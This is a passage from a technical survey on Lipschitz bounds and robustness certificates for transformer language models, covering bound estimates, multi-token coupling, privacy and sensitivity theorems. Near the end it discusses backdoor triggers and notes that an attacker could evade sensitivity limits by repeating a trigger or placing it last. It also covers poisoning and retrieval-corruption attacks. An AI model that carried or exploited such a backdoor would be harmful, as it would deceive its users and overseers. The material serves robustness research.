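For a feed-forward step, L_block is 16 · 16 / 1.1289, or about 227. With α = 1/24, the residual connection reduces this to 23/24 + 227/24, or about 10.4. Twelve such steps multiply the bound by about 10^12, which is far too little to explain the size of the full bound.

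If the input to an attention step has an activation limit of a, the queries, keys and values have norms of at most 16a, so the core has a bound of 256a². The three matrices before the core would together multiply this by 48, but scaling by 1/3 reduces that factor to 16, and the matrix after the core multiplies the bound by another 16. L_block is then 65,536a², and after the residual connection the step multiplies the network's bound by about 2,731a². If a stayed at 1, twelve attention steps would multiply the bound by about 10^41, and the whole network would have a bound of about 10^53.

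But the activation limit a doesn't stay at 1. An attention step can raise it by a factor of about 4.5 and a feed-forward step by a factor of about 10.4, so each layer can raise it by a factor of about 47. The limit is 1 before the first attention step, 47 before the second, 2,200 before the third and about 2.5 × 10^18 before the twelfth. The bound includes the square of each of these limits as a factor. The product of these squares is about 10^221, which brings the full bound to about 10^274.

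| Limit on weight norms | Estimated bound before the output layer | Published bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under 1 | 10, including a factor of 8 applied to the logits |
| 2 | 10^7 | none for this size of model |
| 8 | 10^137 | 10^134 |
| 16 | 10^274 | 10^264 |

A small difference in the weights is enough to account for the estimate being off by a factor of 10^10, since weight norms of 15.3 would give 10^264. The published formulas are also open to interpretation. The formula for activation limits omits the scaling of attention by 1/3, and an estimate without that scaling comes to 10^328. The estimates also leave out the output layer, which would probably add only a few orders of magnitude.

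The method used to enforce the limit also has a large effect on the bound. With a limit of 8, Newhouse and colleagues report bounds of 10^134, 10^110 and 10^105 for three methods, presumably because some methods leave many matrices well below the limit. The three models had similar accuracy. Because the exponent is so sensitive to small changes in weight norms, it is a poor guide to how two models compare in practice.

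With the weight norms still at 16 and α adjusted to the number of residual connections, the same formulas give a bound of about 10^96 for 6 layers, 10^274 for 12 and 10^754 for 24. Doubling the depth nearly triples the exponent because each added layer contributes its own factor and also raises the activation limit for every later attention step.

### When depth costs nothing

An ordinary residual connection adds a step's output to its input, so even a step with a bound of 1 can double the running bound, and 24 such steps can multiply it by almost 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the input and output, introduced in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (Large, Liu and colleagues, 2024). If every step has a bound of 1, the average also has a bound of 1, and so does a stack of any number of them.

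The weighted average also keeps the total bound small when each step has a somewhat larger bound. If each of N steps has a bound of B, the total is (1 + (B − 1)/N)^N, which never exceeds e^(B − 1). For B = 2, that limit is about 2.7, regardless of the number of steps. But B must be a fixed number, and for attention it depends on the activations. Newhouse and colleagues explain that the result of Large and colleagues holds only for activations with an RMS norm of 1, and fails when the norm is larger.

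With weight norms of 1, the activations always satisfy this condition, because they start at 1 or below and no step can make them larger. Each feed-forward step then multiplies the bound by about 0.995 and each attention step by 1, so the bound for all twelve layers is slightly below 1. Multiplying the logits by 8 brings the total to just under 8. The published figure is 10, and the roughly 10 percent overshoot in the weight norms mentioned earlier is more than enough to explain the difference.

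A deep transformer can have a small Lipschitz bound, but it is hard to make one that is also a good language model. The model with weight norms of 1 reached about 21 percent accuracy, compared with 39 percent for an ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues write that they could not get high performance without relaxing the constraint.

One compromise would be to allow large weights but keep the activations small. A layer could scale any vector with an RMS norm above 1 down to 1 and leave other vectors unchanged. This never moves two vectors further apart, so unlike normalization it does not increase the bound. Putting such a layer before each attention step would hold a at 1. Newhouse and colleagues do not test this. With weight norms of 16, the estimate would still be about 10^53, far too large for the certificates in the previous section to be useful.

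### Whether a better calculation would help

All these figures are upper bounds, and the true Lipschitz constant of the model with a bound of 10^264 may be vastly smaller. Its activations provide some evidence for this. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any activation was 160, so no activation vector had an RMS norm above 160, but the calculation of the bound allows for an RMS norm of about 2.5 × 10^18 before the last attention step. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case.

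Measurements on a batch of text don't prove anything about other inputs. But even if someone proved that no vector entering an attention step ever has an RMS norm above 160, the estimate would only fall from 10^274 to about 10^101. That bound is still useless, so tightening the activation limits alone isn't enough.

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, so no known algorithm avoids an explosive growth in running time in the worst case. In a ReLU network, the difficulty comes from the number of patterns that the hidden units can form by being on or off. For any fixed pattern, the network is linear and its slope is easy to compute, but the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope over all patterns that can occur. A network with only 100 hidden units may have up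 to 2^100 patterns.

Some methods give tighter bounds than the simple product without computing the exact constant. The product is usually too large because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) treat the layers jointly. They obtain tighter bounds with semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of hidden units. Newhouse and colleagues mention this work as a way to tighten their own bound but leave it for future research.

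Such methods may not carry over to a transformer. They were built for networks of matrices and simple functions like ReLU. *How Smooth Is Attention?* points out that each of those components has a known, exact Lipschitz constant, whereas self-attention does not. In the estimate above, about 221 of the 274 orders of magnitude come from the activation limits inside the attention bound, so a method would have to show that activations stay small as well as handle the weight matrices better.

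Local bounds avoid this problem by using the activations that actually occur. For a given prompt, anyone with the weights can run the model, read off the activations and attention weights, and compute how strongly the output responds to tiny changes. The result may be small, but it is valid only for inputs so near the prompt that the activations and attention weights can't change much. As the previous section showed, that region may contain no other text, and a different prompt needs a new calculation.

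Lowering local bounds can still be worthwhile where inputs vary continuously. Yudin and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes attention away from near-ties, toward either a single token or an even spread. On CIFAR-100 images, their classifier's accuracy rose from 13.1 to 18.9 percent under one of the stronger attacks but fell from 91.1 to 88.8 percent on clean images. This shows some added resistance to that attack but does not prove resistance to others.

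### What Lipschitz transformers can represent in principle

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* proves a theorem that rules out one way in which small bounds and good performance might be incompatible in a transformer. The theorem concerns functions that take a context and one further token vector, the query, and return a single number. Here a context is a probability distribution over token vectors, and the distance between two contexts is the least average distance that the probability must travel to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein-1 distance).

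The theorem applies to any such function that has a Lipschitz bound of 1 in the query and some bound C in the context, with all vectors in a bounded region. For every ε above zero, there is a transformer with the same two bounds that stays within ε of the function on every input, regardless of the number of tokens in the context.

Unlike in standard transformers, each attention step here subtracts a multiple of the attention output from the query, and the value matrix must equal the matrix that combines queries and keys. Each step is then a move downhill on a convex, bowl-shaped function. If the step is short enough, it never moves two points further apart, so it has a Lipschitz bound of 1 in the query, and so does a stack of many such steps. The feed-forward steps work in the same way.

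This result shows that such networks exist, but it doesn't give a procedure for training one, limit how many layers or how much width it needs, or show that anyone could verify the bound. The proof allows matrices of any size at the network's entrance and exit, then considers only the networks whose overall bounds are small enough. Multiplying the layers' bounds for such a network could give a much looser bound, the same problem that affects ordinary Lipschitz calculations. The paper notes that the permitted step size depends on the range of inputs each layer receives, which is hard to estimate.

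The proof applies only to networks with a single output, because it relies on taking the larger or smaller of two numbers, and vectors have no such order. In theory, one could get around this by using a separate network for each logit. If the output norm measures the largest change in any single logit, the combined bound is no worse than the individual ones, but the model would need about 50,000 networks.

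The Lipschitz bound in the context, C, is harder to keep small. Replacing one token in a context of 1,000 changes only a thousandth of the distribution, so if the two token vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the output can change by at most C/1,000. For the word "not" to shift a logit by 5 in such a prompt, C would have to be at least 5,000. The theorem permits any C, so it allows a model that handles negation correctly, but that model's C would have to grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

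## From one next-token prediction to a whole generated text

The bounds so far apply to a single run of the network, which produces the logits for one token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 runs, and each chosen token becomes part of the input to the next run. To see what a Lipschitz bound implies for the whole answer, suppose a change to the prompt, such as swapping one token, moves no logit by more than δ, whatever the model has written so far. If we measure the change in output by the largest change in any logit, then δ is the Lipschitz bound L times the size of the change in the embeddings.

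### What a logit bound gives for one token

If every logit moves by at most δ, each logit's exponential changes by a factor between e^(−δ) and e^δ. Softmax divides by the sum of these exponentials, which changes by a factor in the same range, so each token's probability changes by a factor between e^(−2δ) and e^(2δ). With δ = 0.1, a token's probability rises by at most about 22 percent.

The total variation distance between two next-token distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of tokens. In *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, Cohen and Fausti (2023) prove that this distance is at most tanh(H/4) for any two distributions, where H is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio between them minus the logarithm of the smallest. For two softmax outputs, H equals the largest logit shift minus the smallest, which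 is at most 2δ, so the distance is at most tanh(δ/2).

This limit can be reached. Suppose δ = 1 and a group of tokens has a combined probability of 27 percent. If all their logits rise by 1 and all the others fall by 1, the group's probability rises to 73 percent. That increase of 46 points equals the limit, tanh(1/2). For small δ, the limit is about δ/2.

Sampling divides the logits by the temperature T, so the logit bound δ becomes δ/T. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that no token's probability can then change by more than δ/(2T). The same δ allows ten times as much change at a temperature of 0.1 as at 1. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and the bound no longer rules out any change in probability.

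For the transformer with an enforced bound of 10, the guarantee already fails at this stage. Under the favorable assumptions used earlier, its bound was 277 in the largest-single-logit norm. Swapping two tokens whose embeddings are at right angles then allows δ to be about 392. Since tanh(196) is almost exactly 1, the bound allows the next-token probabilities to change completely.

### Coupling two texts

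Suppose the model answers two prompts, the original and the changed one, and at every step the two next-token distributions are within total variation distance ε as long as the texts so far agree. A coupling is a way to draw two random samples together while each keeps its own distribution. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes the standard one. The first text's token is drawn from the first distribution, where it has probability p. If its probability q in the second distribution is at least p, the second text takes the same token. If q is smaller, the second text takes it with probability q/p, and otherwise draws from the tokens that the second distribution favors more than the first does. The two tokens then agree with probability 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the highest probability any coupling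 can achieve.

At the first step, the two texts therefore agree with probability at least 1 − ε. If they agree, the contexts at the second step still differ only in the original prompt, so the same ε applies again. After T steps, the two texts are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, and the chance that they have diverged is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

The chance of divergence also limits the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole answers. The probability that an answer has any given property, such as containing a dangerous instruction, therefore can't differ between the two prompts by more than that chance. The coupling is used only in the proof, so the limit holds even if nobody samples this way.

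For 1,000 tokens, the limit is 63 percent when ε = 0.001, which is too weak to be much of a guarantee, and 1 percent when ε = 0.00001. Since ε is about δ/2, the 1 percent limit requires δ to be near 0.00002.

If swapping one token can move no logit by more than 0.00002, a "yes" with a probability of 50 percent can rise to at most 50.001 percent, so the model could hardly respond to a negation. In the norm of Newhouse and colleagues, even rewriting the whole prompt at the same length is at most about 1.4 times as large a change as swapping one token for another at right angles to it. So a Lipschitz bound that keeps whole answers within 1 percent after such a swap also keeps them within about 1.4 percent for any two prompts of equal length, even if they share no words, which means the model would have to ignore its prompt almost entirely.

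The coupling argument is more conservative than necessary, though, because it uses only the total variation distance at each step. Suppose a model never writes the word "warning" after one prompt and writes it with probability 0.001 at each step after the other. About 63 percent of its 1,000-token answers to the second prompt contain the word and no answer to the first does, so the limit of 63 percent is essentially exact here. But a logit bound rules this case out, since it doesn't allow a probability to go from zero to a positive value.

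A better calculation uses the ratios. If no logit moves by more than δ, the relative entropy between the two next-token distributions is at most δ²/2. Relative entropy adds up over tokens, so it is at most Tδ²/2 for a text of T tokens, and Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit of δ√T/2 on the total variation distance. For δ = 0.002, which corresponds to ε = 0.001, the limit for 1,000 tokens falls from 63 percent to about 3 percent. Keeping it within 1 percent then requires δ to be about 0.0006 rather than 0.00002. This is 30 times more lenient, but the consequence for prompts is the same because the new limit is also proportional to δ. A bound that keeps the distance within 1 percent after one right-angle swap still keeps it within 1.4 percent after a complete rewrite.

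Running both prompts with the same random numbers usually produces more divergence than these limits suggest, because the optimal coupling needs both distributions at each step and a fixed random seed gives the two runs only the same noise. A common way to share noise is the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest sum. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for generating altered versions of student writing, records these numbers and replays them after changing the model's input. Daliri and colleagues prove that tokens drawn this way agree with probability at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), so the chance of disagreement at each step can be almost twice the optimum.

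Other samplers can do much worse. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, studied the method of lining up all tokens in a fixed order and using one random number to select a place in the line. For artificial distributions with a total variation distance of 0.18, the optimal coupling chose the same token from both distributions 82 percent of the time. The fixed-order method did so between 0.4 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the vocabulary size and how peaked the distributions were.

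### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding is discontinuous at ties, whatever the Lipschitz bound, but away from ties it allows a stronger guarantee than sampling does. If no logit can change by more than δ, the greedy choice stays the same whenever the top logit exceeds every other logit by more than 2δ.

The step-by-step argument also works here, without probabilities. If the margin exceeds 2δ at the first step, both prompts produce the same first token. The contexts at the second step then differ only in the prompt, so δ applies there as well. If the margin exceeds 2δ at every step of the text the model produced from the original prompt, the changed prompt would produce the same text. Checking this requires only the margins from the original run. Length by itself does not weaken the guarantee. With a margin of 5 at every step, it holds for any δ below 2.5, whether the text has one step or 1,000.

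But the smallest margin in the text determines how large δ may be. If 999 steps have a margin of 5 and one has a margin of 0.01, δ must stay below 0.005, a limit 500 times smaller than if every margin were 5. A margin of 0.01 means that the runner-up is only 1 percent less likely than the leader, which can easily happen when two phrasings fit equally well. Once the choice at that step changes, the later margins no longer help, because they apply only to the original text. If each step independently had a 1 percent chance of being a near-tie, only about one in 23,000 texts of 1,000 tokens would contain none.

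Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, faced the same problem with a different threat, an attacker who alters k training examples. They split the training data among many models that vote on each token. At worst, each altered example moves one vote from the leading token to the runner-up, so a lead of 2k + 1 votes is safe, just as a margin above 2δ is. Each token's certificate assumes that the earlier tokens are unchanged, so the whole text is only as secure as its least secure token. For models tuned on human preferences, they report certified stretches of 8 tokens.

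Many of the changes that break such a certificate are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker compare an answer that begins "You should clean the surface" with one that begins "To sanitize the counter-top" and goes on to recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Only the advice to mix the chemicals is dangerous, but a guarantee that nothing changes fails at the first word. They therefore define a second guarantee, validity, under which the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful phrase. With nine altered training examples, they certified validity in more than 90 percent of cases over stretches of more than 20 tokens.

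The same idea works with a logit bound. Greedy decoding cannot produce a specific harmful text if, in at least one step, the text's next token has a logit more than 2δ below the highest logit, given the prompt and the earlier part of the text. Guaranteeing that the output doesn't change, by contrast, requires a large enough margin at every step. But to exclude harmful texts this way, someone has to list them, and there are far too many ways to phrase the same advice.

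Another option is to follow both branches at a near-tie. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) does this for systems that answer from retrieved passages, some of which an attacker may have written. At each step, its certification procedure uses the gap between the top two tokens to determine which tokens the attacker could make the system produce, and keeps every partial answer that remains possible. A guarantee then requires every answer in the final set to be acceptable. With two possible continuations at each of ten near-ties, the set can contain 1,024 texts.

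The greedy certificate also covers sampling when the random numbers are fixed. The Gumbel-max trick adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest result, so a margin above 2δ between the top two noisy logits guarantees the same token for that noise. Both guarantees require software that computes the same logits every time it gets the same input, which ordinary servers often fail to do.

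### Bounded logits in private text generation

Differential privacy guarantees that the distribution of a procedure's outputs changes little when one person's record is added, removed or replaced. A standard way to achieve it is the exponential mechanism, which scores each option and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its rescaled score. The guarantee's strength depends on the sensitivity, the largest amount by which one record can change any score. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) explains that ordinary sampling from a language model is an exponential mechanism if the logits have bounded sensitivity. At a temperature of 1, a sensitivity of δ gives a privacy loss of 2δ per token, the same exponent as in the probability ratios above.

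These losses add up over a text. Under the simplest rule, 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.01 each have a total loss of 10. A sharper rule accounts for the fact that the losses partly cancel, but its guarantee has a small probability of failing. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani et al., 2026) uses such a formula for answers based on private examples in the prompt. For the same 1,000 tokens and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives a total of about 1.8.

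*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) applies this to longer texts, such as synthetic medical notes modeled on real ones. For each token, it runs the language model once without any private document and once with each of B private documents. It subtracts the logits without a document from the logits with each document, clips every difference to between −C and C, averages the clipped differences over the B documents, and adds the average to the logits without a document. Replacing one document with an empty one then changes each logit by at most C/B.

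This gives an exact δ for an ordinary model without limiting its weights or multiplying layer bounds. The distance between token embeddings doesn't matter, because the cutoff applies whatever the document contains. Vinod and colleagues also don't restrict the influence of the user's request. Cutting off only the differences worked with a cutoff of about 1, while an earlier method that cut off the logits themselves needed about 8. With a cutoff of 1, the earlier method made the next-token distribution almost uniform.

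Their main experiments used a privacy budget of 10, again with a failure probability of one in a million. They measured text quality with MAUVE, which scores how statistically similar generated texts are to real ones. On hospital discharge summaries, a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored about 71 to 74 percent, using 8 to 16 runs of the model per token. It scored 68.56 percent without any private documents, so the documents raised the score by only a few points. At the strictest budget tested, with seven documents, the score was 66.9 percent, slightly lower than with none.

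A budget of 10 is also a loose limit by the standards of robustness, since it allows the probability of an outcome to grow by a factor of about 22,000. For texts of up to 500 tokens, it corresponds to a δ of roughly 0.07 per token, and the formula δ√T/2 then gives a limit of about 80 percent on the total variation distance between whole texts. Even this weak limit left the documents with little influence on the text. That is acceptable when each document is one of several and none should matter much, but the text has to depend heavily on a user's question.

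The work on privacy also shows that the ratio bound can fail under top-k sampling, a common rule that samples only from the k tokens with the highest logits. However small δ is, a change in the logits can push a token out of the top k and reduce its probability to zero. Vinod and colleagues avoid this by choosing the candidates from logits computed without the private documents and adding a few tokens that the documents could have moved into the top k. A Lipschitz bound on a model's logits would need a similar precaution to bound probability ratios under top-k sampling.

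### Agents

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files, and reads the results before it continues. The coupling argument assumes that while the generated texts agree, the two contexts differ only in the original prompt. With tools, the two runs make the same calls as long as their texts agree, but those calls can return different results, so the contexts may differ in more than the prompt.

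The proof still works for a tool that always returns the same answer to the same call, such as a calculator. A search engine's results may vary at random, but if the variation doesn't depend on which prompt the agent received, the proof can use the same results for both runs. The proof fails when the environment itself depends on the prompt. For example, a tool might read the prompt from a log file, or an attacker who changes the prompt might also change a web page that the agent will visit.

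To repair the argument, one has to assume a limit on the environment as well. Suppose that as long as the two histories agree, the distributions of each tool result differ by at most η in total variation distance. With K tool calls, the chance of divergence is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T · (1 − η)^K.

For 1,000 tokens at ε = 0.00001 and 20 tool calls at η = 0.01, the chance of divergence can reach about 19 percent, nearly all of it due to the tools. No property of the model's weights can establish η. Agents also tend to generate more text, and over 100,000 tokens, ε = 0.00001 allows a 63 percent chance of divergence even with perfectly predictable tools.

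If the model's own bound had to cover differences in tool results, no logit could move much when a result changed. The agent would then be nearly insensitive to what its tools return, which would defeat the purpose of having them.

Divergence can also do more harm in a tool call than in a chat, because a single token may be the amount in a bank transfer. Ghitu and Wicker use this example and certify tool calls separately from the surrounding text, against attackers who alter up to 0.5 percent of the training data. Their certificate covers the model's call but not what the bank's software does with it.

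Mahale shows that replaying an agent's run with a changed prompt can easily give a misleading measure of how much the change matters. In an invented four-step agent, changing a step with no path to the outcome appeared to have exactly the same effect as changing the retrieval step that decided the outcome, because the test drew new random numbers for all later steps. When the test reused the original random numbers, the irrelevant step had zero effect. However, in about one run in ten, the retrieval step also had exactly zero effect, because its direct influence and its influence through a later step canceled out. Replays also can't undo real side effects, such as an email sent during the first run. Mahale notes that the closest earlier work used simulated tools and left real side effects out of scope.

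## Limits on transformers proved from bounded sensitivity

Limits on sensitivity support some proofs about what a transformer cannot do. These proofs start from the fact that attention takes an average. In a long text, each token has only a small share of that average, so a task in which changing any single token can reverse the answer is hard for a transformer.

### One token among many

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved a sensitivity bound for transformers with fixed weights and ordinary softmax attention. Changing any one of the n input tokens except the last moves the final vector at the last position by at most K/n, where K depends on the weights but not on n.

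The proof follows the change through the layers. Because the weights are fixed and the inputs bounded, every attention score lies between −A and A for some constant A. The softmax therefore gives no token a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). Suppose that at some layer the vector at the changed position has moved by a fixed amount, and every other vector by at most order 1/n. This holds at the input, where the other vectors haven't moved.

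In the next layer, each of the other positions takes a weighted average. The changed token contributes a fixed amount times a weight of order 1/n. The remaining tokens contribute changes of order 1/n, with weights that sum to at most 1. The attention weights also shift by a total of order 1/n, a term that Hahn's printed proof leaves out. The feed-forward step multiplies the resulting change by at most its Lipschitz constant. So the change at these positions is still of order 1/n after any fixed number of layers.

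Hahn's result amounts to a Lipschitz bound on text, where the distance between two prompts is the fraction of tokens that differ. A bound in the norm used by Newhouse and colleagues can't express this result, because that norm counts changing one token as much as changing n tokens.

Hahn applies the sensitivity bound to parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit reverses the answer, but in a string of length n it changes the model's probabilities by only about 1/n. Suppose the probability of "odd" can differ by at most 2 percentage points between two strings that differ in one bit. At best, the model gives the right answer a probability of 51 percent on both strings. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer, is then 0.97 bits per string, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip.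 As n grows, the cross-entropy approaches 1 bit.

This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, since greedy decoding is right every time if the model always gives the correct answer a probability of 51 percent. Hahn explains that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

K can also be enormous. In the proof, each layer multiplies it by at least 4(1 + e^(2A))². With 12 layers, one attention head per layer and A = 1, K is above 10^29 for a token change of size 1, so the bound excludes nothing at any realistic prompt length. A token's actual effect may shrink at much shorter lengths, but the proof doesn't establish where. Hahn also points out that for any maximum length, there is a transformer that handles all strings up to that length perfectly, as long as its size or its weights may grow with the maximum.

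### Ways around the limit

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that decides parity for strings of any length. Its first attention layer averages over all positions to get k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the length of the string. A feed-forward step then marks position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, so the sign of the difference between their outputs shows whether k is odd.

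The construction always gives the right answer, but by a very small margin. For even n, the final score has size 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant of the construction. At n = 1,000 this is at most 0.000002, so the probability of the right answer exceeds one half by no more than 0.0000005. The cross-entropy approaches 1 bit as n grows, as Hahn's result requires.

Layer normalization can make the answer confident, because it amplifies very small vectors and can turn a score of 0.000002 into 5. Chiang and Cholak prove that the cross-entropy can then be arbitrarily low at every length, but only if the normalization's constant ε is exactly zero. Every implementation they know of uses a positive ε, and with ε = 10^−5 a normalization step can amplify a difference by a factor of at most about 316. Hahn's limit then applies again, and in their tests the cross-entropy still rose with length.

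Their other remedy is to multiply all attention scores by log n. The scores then have no fixed limit A, so the first step of Hahn's proof fails. They demonstrate this on a simpler task, deciding whether the first symbol of a string is a one. With ordinary attention, the weight on the first symbol falls toward zero as the string grows, but with the scaling it can stay above one half. Transformers trained without the scaling on strings of about 10 symbols did hardly better than chance on strings of 1,000, while those trained with it had perfect accuracy.

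The scaling also helped a little on real text. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, models trained only on sentences of up to 20 tokens scored 12.4 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) on longer sentences with the scaling and 11.4 without it. The scaling made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

Chiang and Cholak tried many settings but never got a transformer to learn parity. When they slightly changed a single weight of their own solution, the cross-entropy rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have little chance of finding the right value.

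### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Hahn's limit covers the first-symbol task as well as parity, yet transformers usually learn the first-symbol task and fail at parity. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute the difference to how many tokens matter. They measure this by average sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no function is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. It is n for parity, 1 for the first-symbol task and about √n for majority (whether more than half of the bits are ones).

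They first prove that a transformer can compute a very sensitive function only if its weights are large or its normalization layers amplify strongly. For parity, the required combination of the two grows roughly as √n. For the first-symbol task and majority, it doesn't have to grow on average.

Their main theorem is about small random changes to the weights. It applies to encoders (transformers in which every position attends to the whole input) whose vector dimension is more than 12 times the number of layers. If such a model computes parity exactly, with outputs of 1 and −1, then however small the random change, the output moves by a mean squared amount of nearly 1 on long enough inputs, as much as if every output became 0. Solutions to parity are therefore isolated points in weight space, and the error on long inputs rises steeply around them. The theorem does not imply such steepness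 for functions whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than the input length n.

Hahn and Rofin tested this on small encoders trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random initializations for each task and length. They measured steepness by adding random noise to the trained weights and recording how far the outputs moved. Steepness grew steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew for the other tasks. During training on 25-bit parity, it rose sharply as the loss fell.

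In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labeled by random functions. When the models labeled the remaining strings, the resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones. This tendency is a form of predictability that arose without enforcement, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin caution that a bias toward low sensitivity may not help on real data. Their theorem describes the shape of the loss as inputs grow long, and doesn't establish which functions training will find.

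Writing down intermediate results removes the difficulty. If the model outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends on only two symbols, the previous result and the next bit. Models trained this way stayed insensitive to weight noise even at lengths around 300. A limit proved for a single run of the network therefore doesn't apply to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

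### Models that read from left to right

Language models use masked attention, which complicates Hahn's argument because early tokens affect more of the computation. Suppose every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. Changing the first of 1,000 tokens then moves the average at position 2 by a half, at position 3 by a third, and so on. In the second layer, the last position averages these changes and moves by about 0.0075, compared with 0.001 if every position could see the whole text.

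Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that for any tolerance ε there is a fraction δ such that if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, no next-token probability differs by more than ε. The same δ works for every length. The early positions may change a lot, but in a long prompt they make up only a small part of what the last position averages.

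The theorem applies to transformers with fixed weights, continuous operations and bounded position signals, such as the rotary encoding common in current models. It doesn't cover attention scores scaled by log n. It doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, so it gives no formula for δ.

A second theorem follows from the first. Suppose a model has learned the sequence 0000…, meaning that on every long enough stretch of zeros, "0" leads every other token by a fixed margin. If less than a small fraction δ of the zeros become ones, "0" still leads. A sequence with a one in every thousandth place differs from all zeros in 0.1 percent of its positions, so if δ is larger than 0.1 percent, the model will predict "0" where a one should come. No single transformer of this kind can therefore learn every repeating pattern, although for any finite collection of patterns, there is one that can learn them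 all. A transformer could predict every repeating pattern correctly only if its margins shrank toward zero, as in the parity construction.

Pasten and colleagues looked for these effects in real models. They gave several models a string of 190 zeros and flipped some at random. Flipping one digit never changed the predicted next token in 100 trials per model, and flipping nine changed it in only two models. Flips near the end had the most effect. This is a weak test, though, because a person who saw one stray digit among 190 zeros would also guess zero.

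A more practical test used 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and in a version with a one-token syntax error. The task was to determine whether each version would compile. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers to the two versions in 21 percent of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 never did. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still failed in at least 20 percent of cases. These failures are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm it. A model may simply be bad at finding syntax errors, and without a value for δ nobody can tell whether the theorem applies to prompts this short.

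The same doubt applies to the test of repeating patterns. Llama-2-7b failed once the period passed a critical length, as predicted, but that length grew when the prompt contained more repetitions, so some of the failures may be due to too few repetitions in the prompt. Two small Gemma models showed no such limit in the range tested.

### How much a prompt can teach

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* uses a Lipschitz constant to prove a limit on what a developer can teach a fixed model through a soft prompt. The prompt must make the model return a chosen output vector, to within some error, for each of k inputs. The proof assumes bounded vectors and leaves out layer normalization.

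The proof is a counting argument. If the model has Lipschitz constant L, two prompts that are close enough give nearly the same outputs. The space of prompts therefore divides into a finite number of small cells, and the prompts in each cell can produce only one list of outputs. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with k. Once k exceeds a fixed multiple of the prompt's length, there are far more lists than cells, so prompts can produce almost none of the lists.

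This multiple depends on L only through its logarithm, so even a very loose bound, such as the 10^264 that was useless for certificates, gives a usable result. Suppose each output is a single vector that must be correct to within 1 percent of the largest possible length. The counting argument then gives a limit of about 2.3 input-output pairs per prompt vector for L = 10, and about 175 for L = 10^264.

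The result rules out using a prompt to reach most lists of arbitrary vectors. The answers people want from a model are not arbitrary, and usually only the top token has to be right, so a model may learn many more real facts from a prompt than this limit suggests.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* also proves a limit that holds for prompts of any length, and presents the result as the first formal proof that performance degrades in long contexts. The limit is far too high to explain the degradation people observe. With L = 1, vectors of length at most 1 and 768 entries per vector, the published formula gives a limit of roughly 10^231 pairs. The paper proves both limits but does not test them on real models.

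### Inability as a safety guarantee

These theorems rule out abilities, such as computing parity in one run, but they don't rule out harmful outputs. A model that answers every prompt with the same dangerous instructions has zero sensitivity, so it is consistent with all of the theorems.

A proven inability could still be useful if some harmful behavior depended on high sensitivity. A plausible case is a backdoor, where someone trains a model to behave normally until a secret trigger word appears. Hahn's result, and that of Pasten and colleagues for masked attention, imply that a single trigger token in a long enough prompt can hardly affect the next token unless it comes last. But Hahn's constants put the required length beyond 10^29 tokens in the example above, and Pasten and colleagues give no length. An attacker could also get around this limit by repeating the trigger until it made up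 a fixed share of the prompt, or by putting it at the end.

The same limit would apply both to the trigger and to text that should influence the model's output. If a context grew long enough while the weights stayed fixed, a developer's one-sentence safety instruction near the start would lose nearly all its influence on the next token.

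## Language models trained under an enforced bound

The Lipschitz bounds proved for attention depend on how large the attention scores can get, which ordinary training does not limit. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with a cap on the norm of every weight matrix, first on Shakespeare and then on web text. These appear to be the only published language models with a calculated Lipschitz bound enforced throughout training.

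### Holding the weights below a limit

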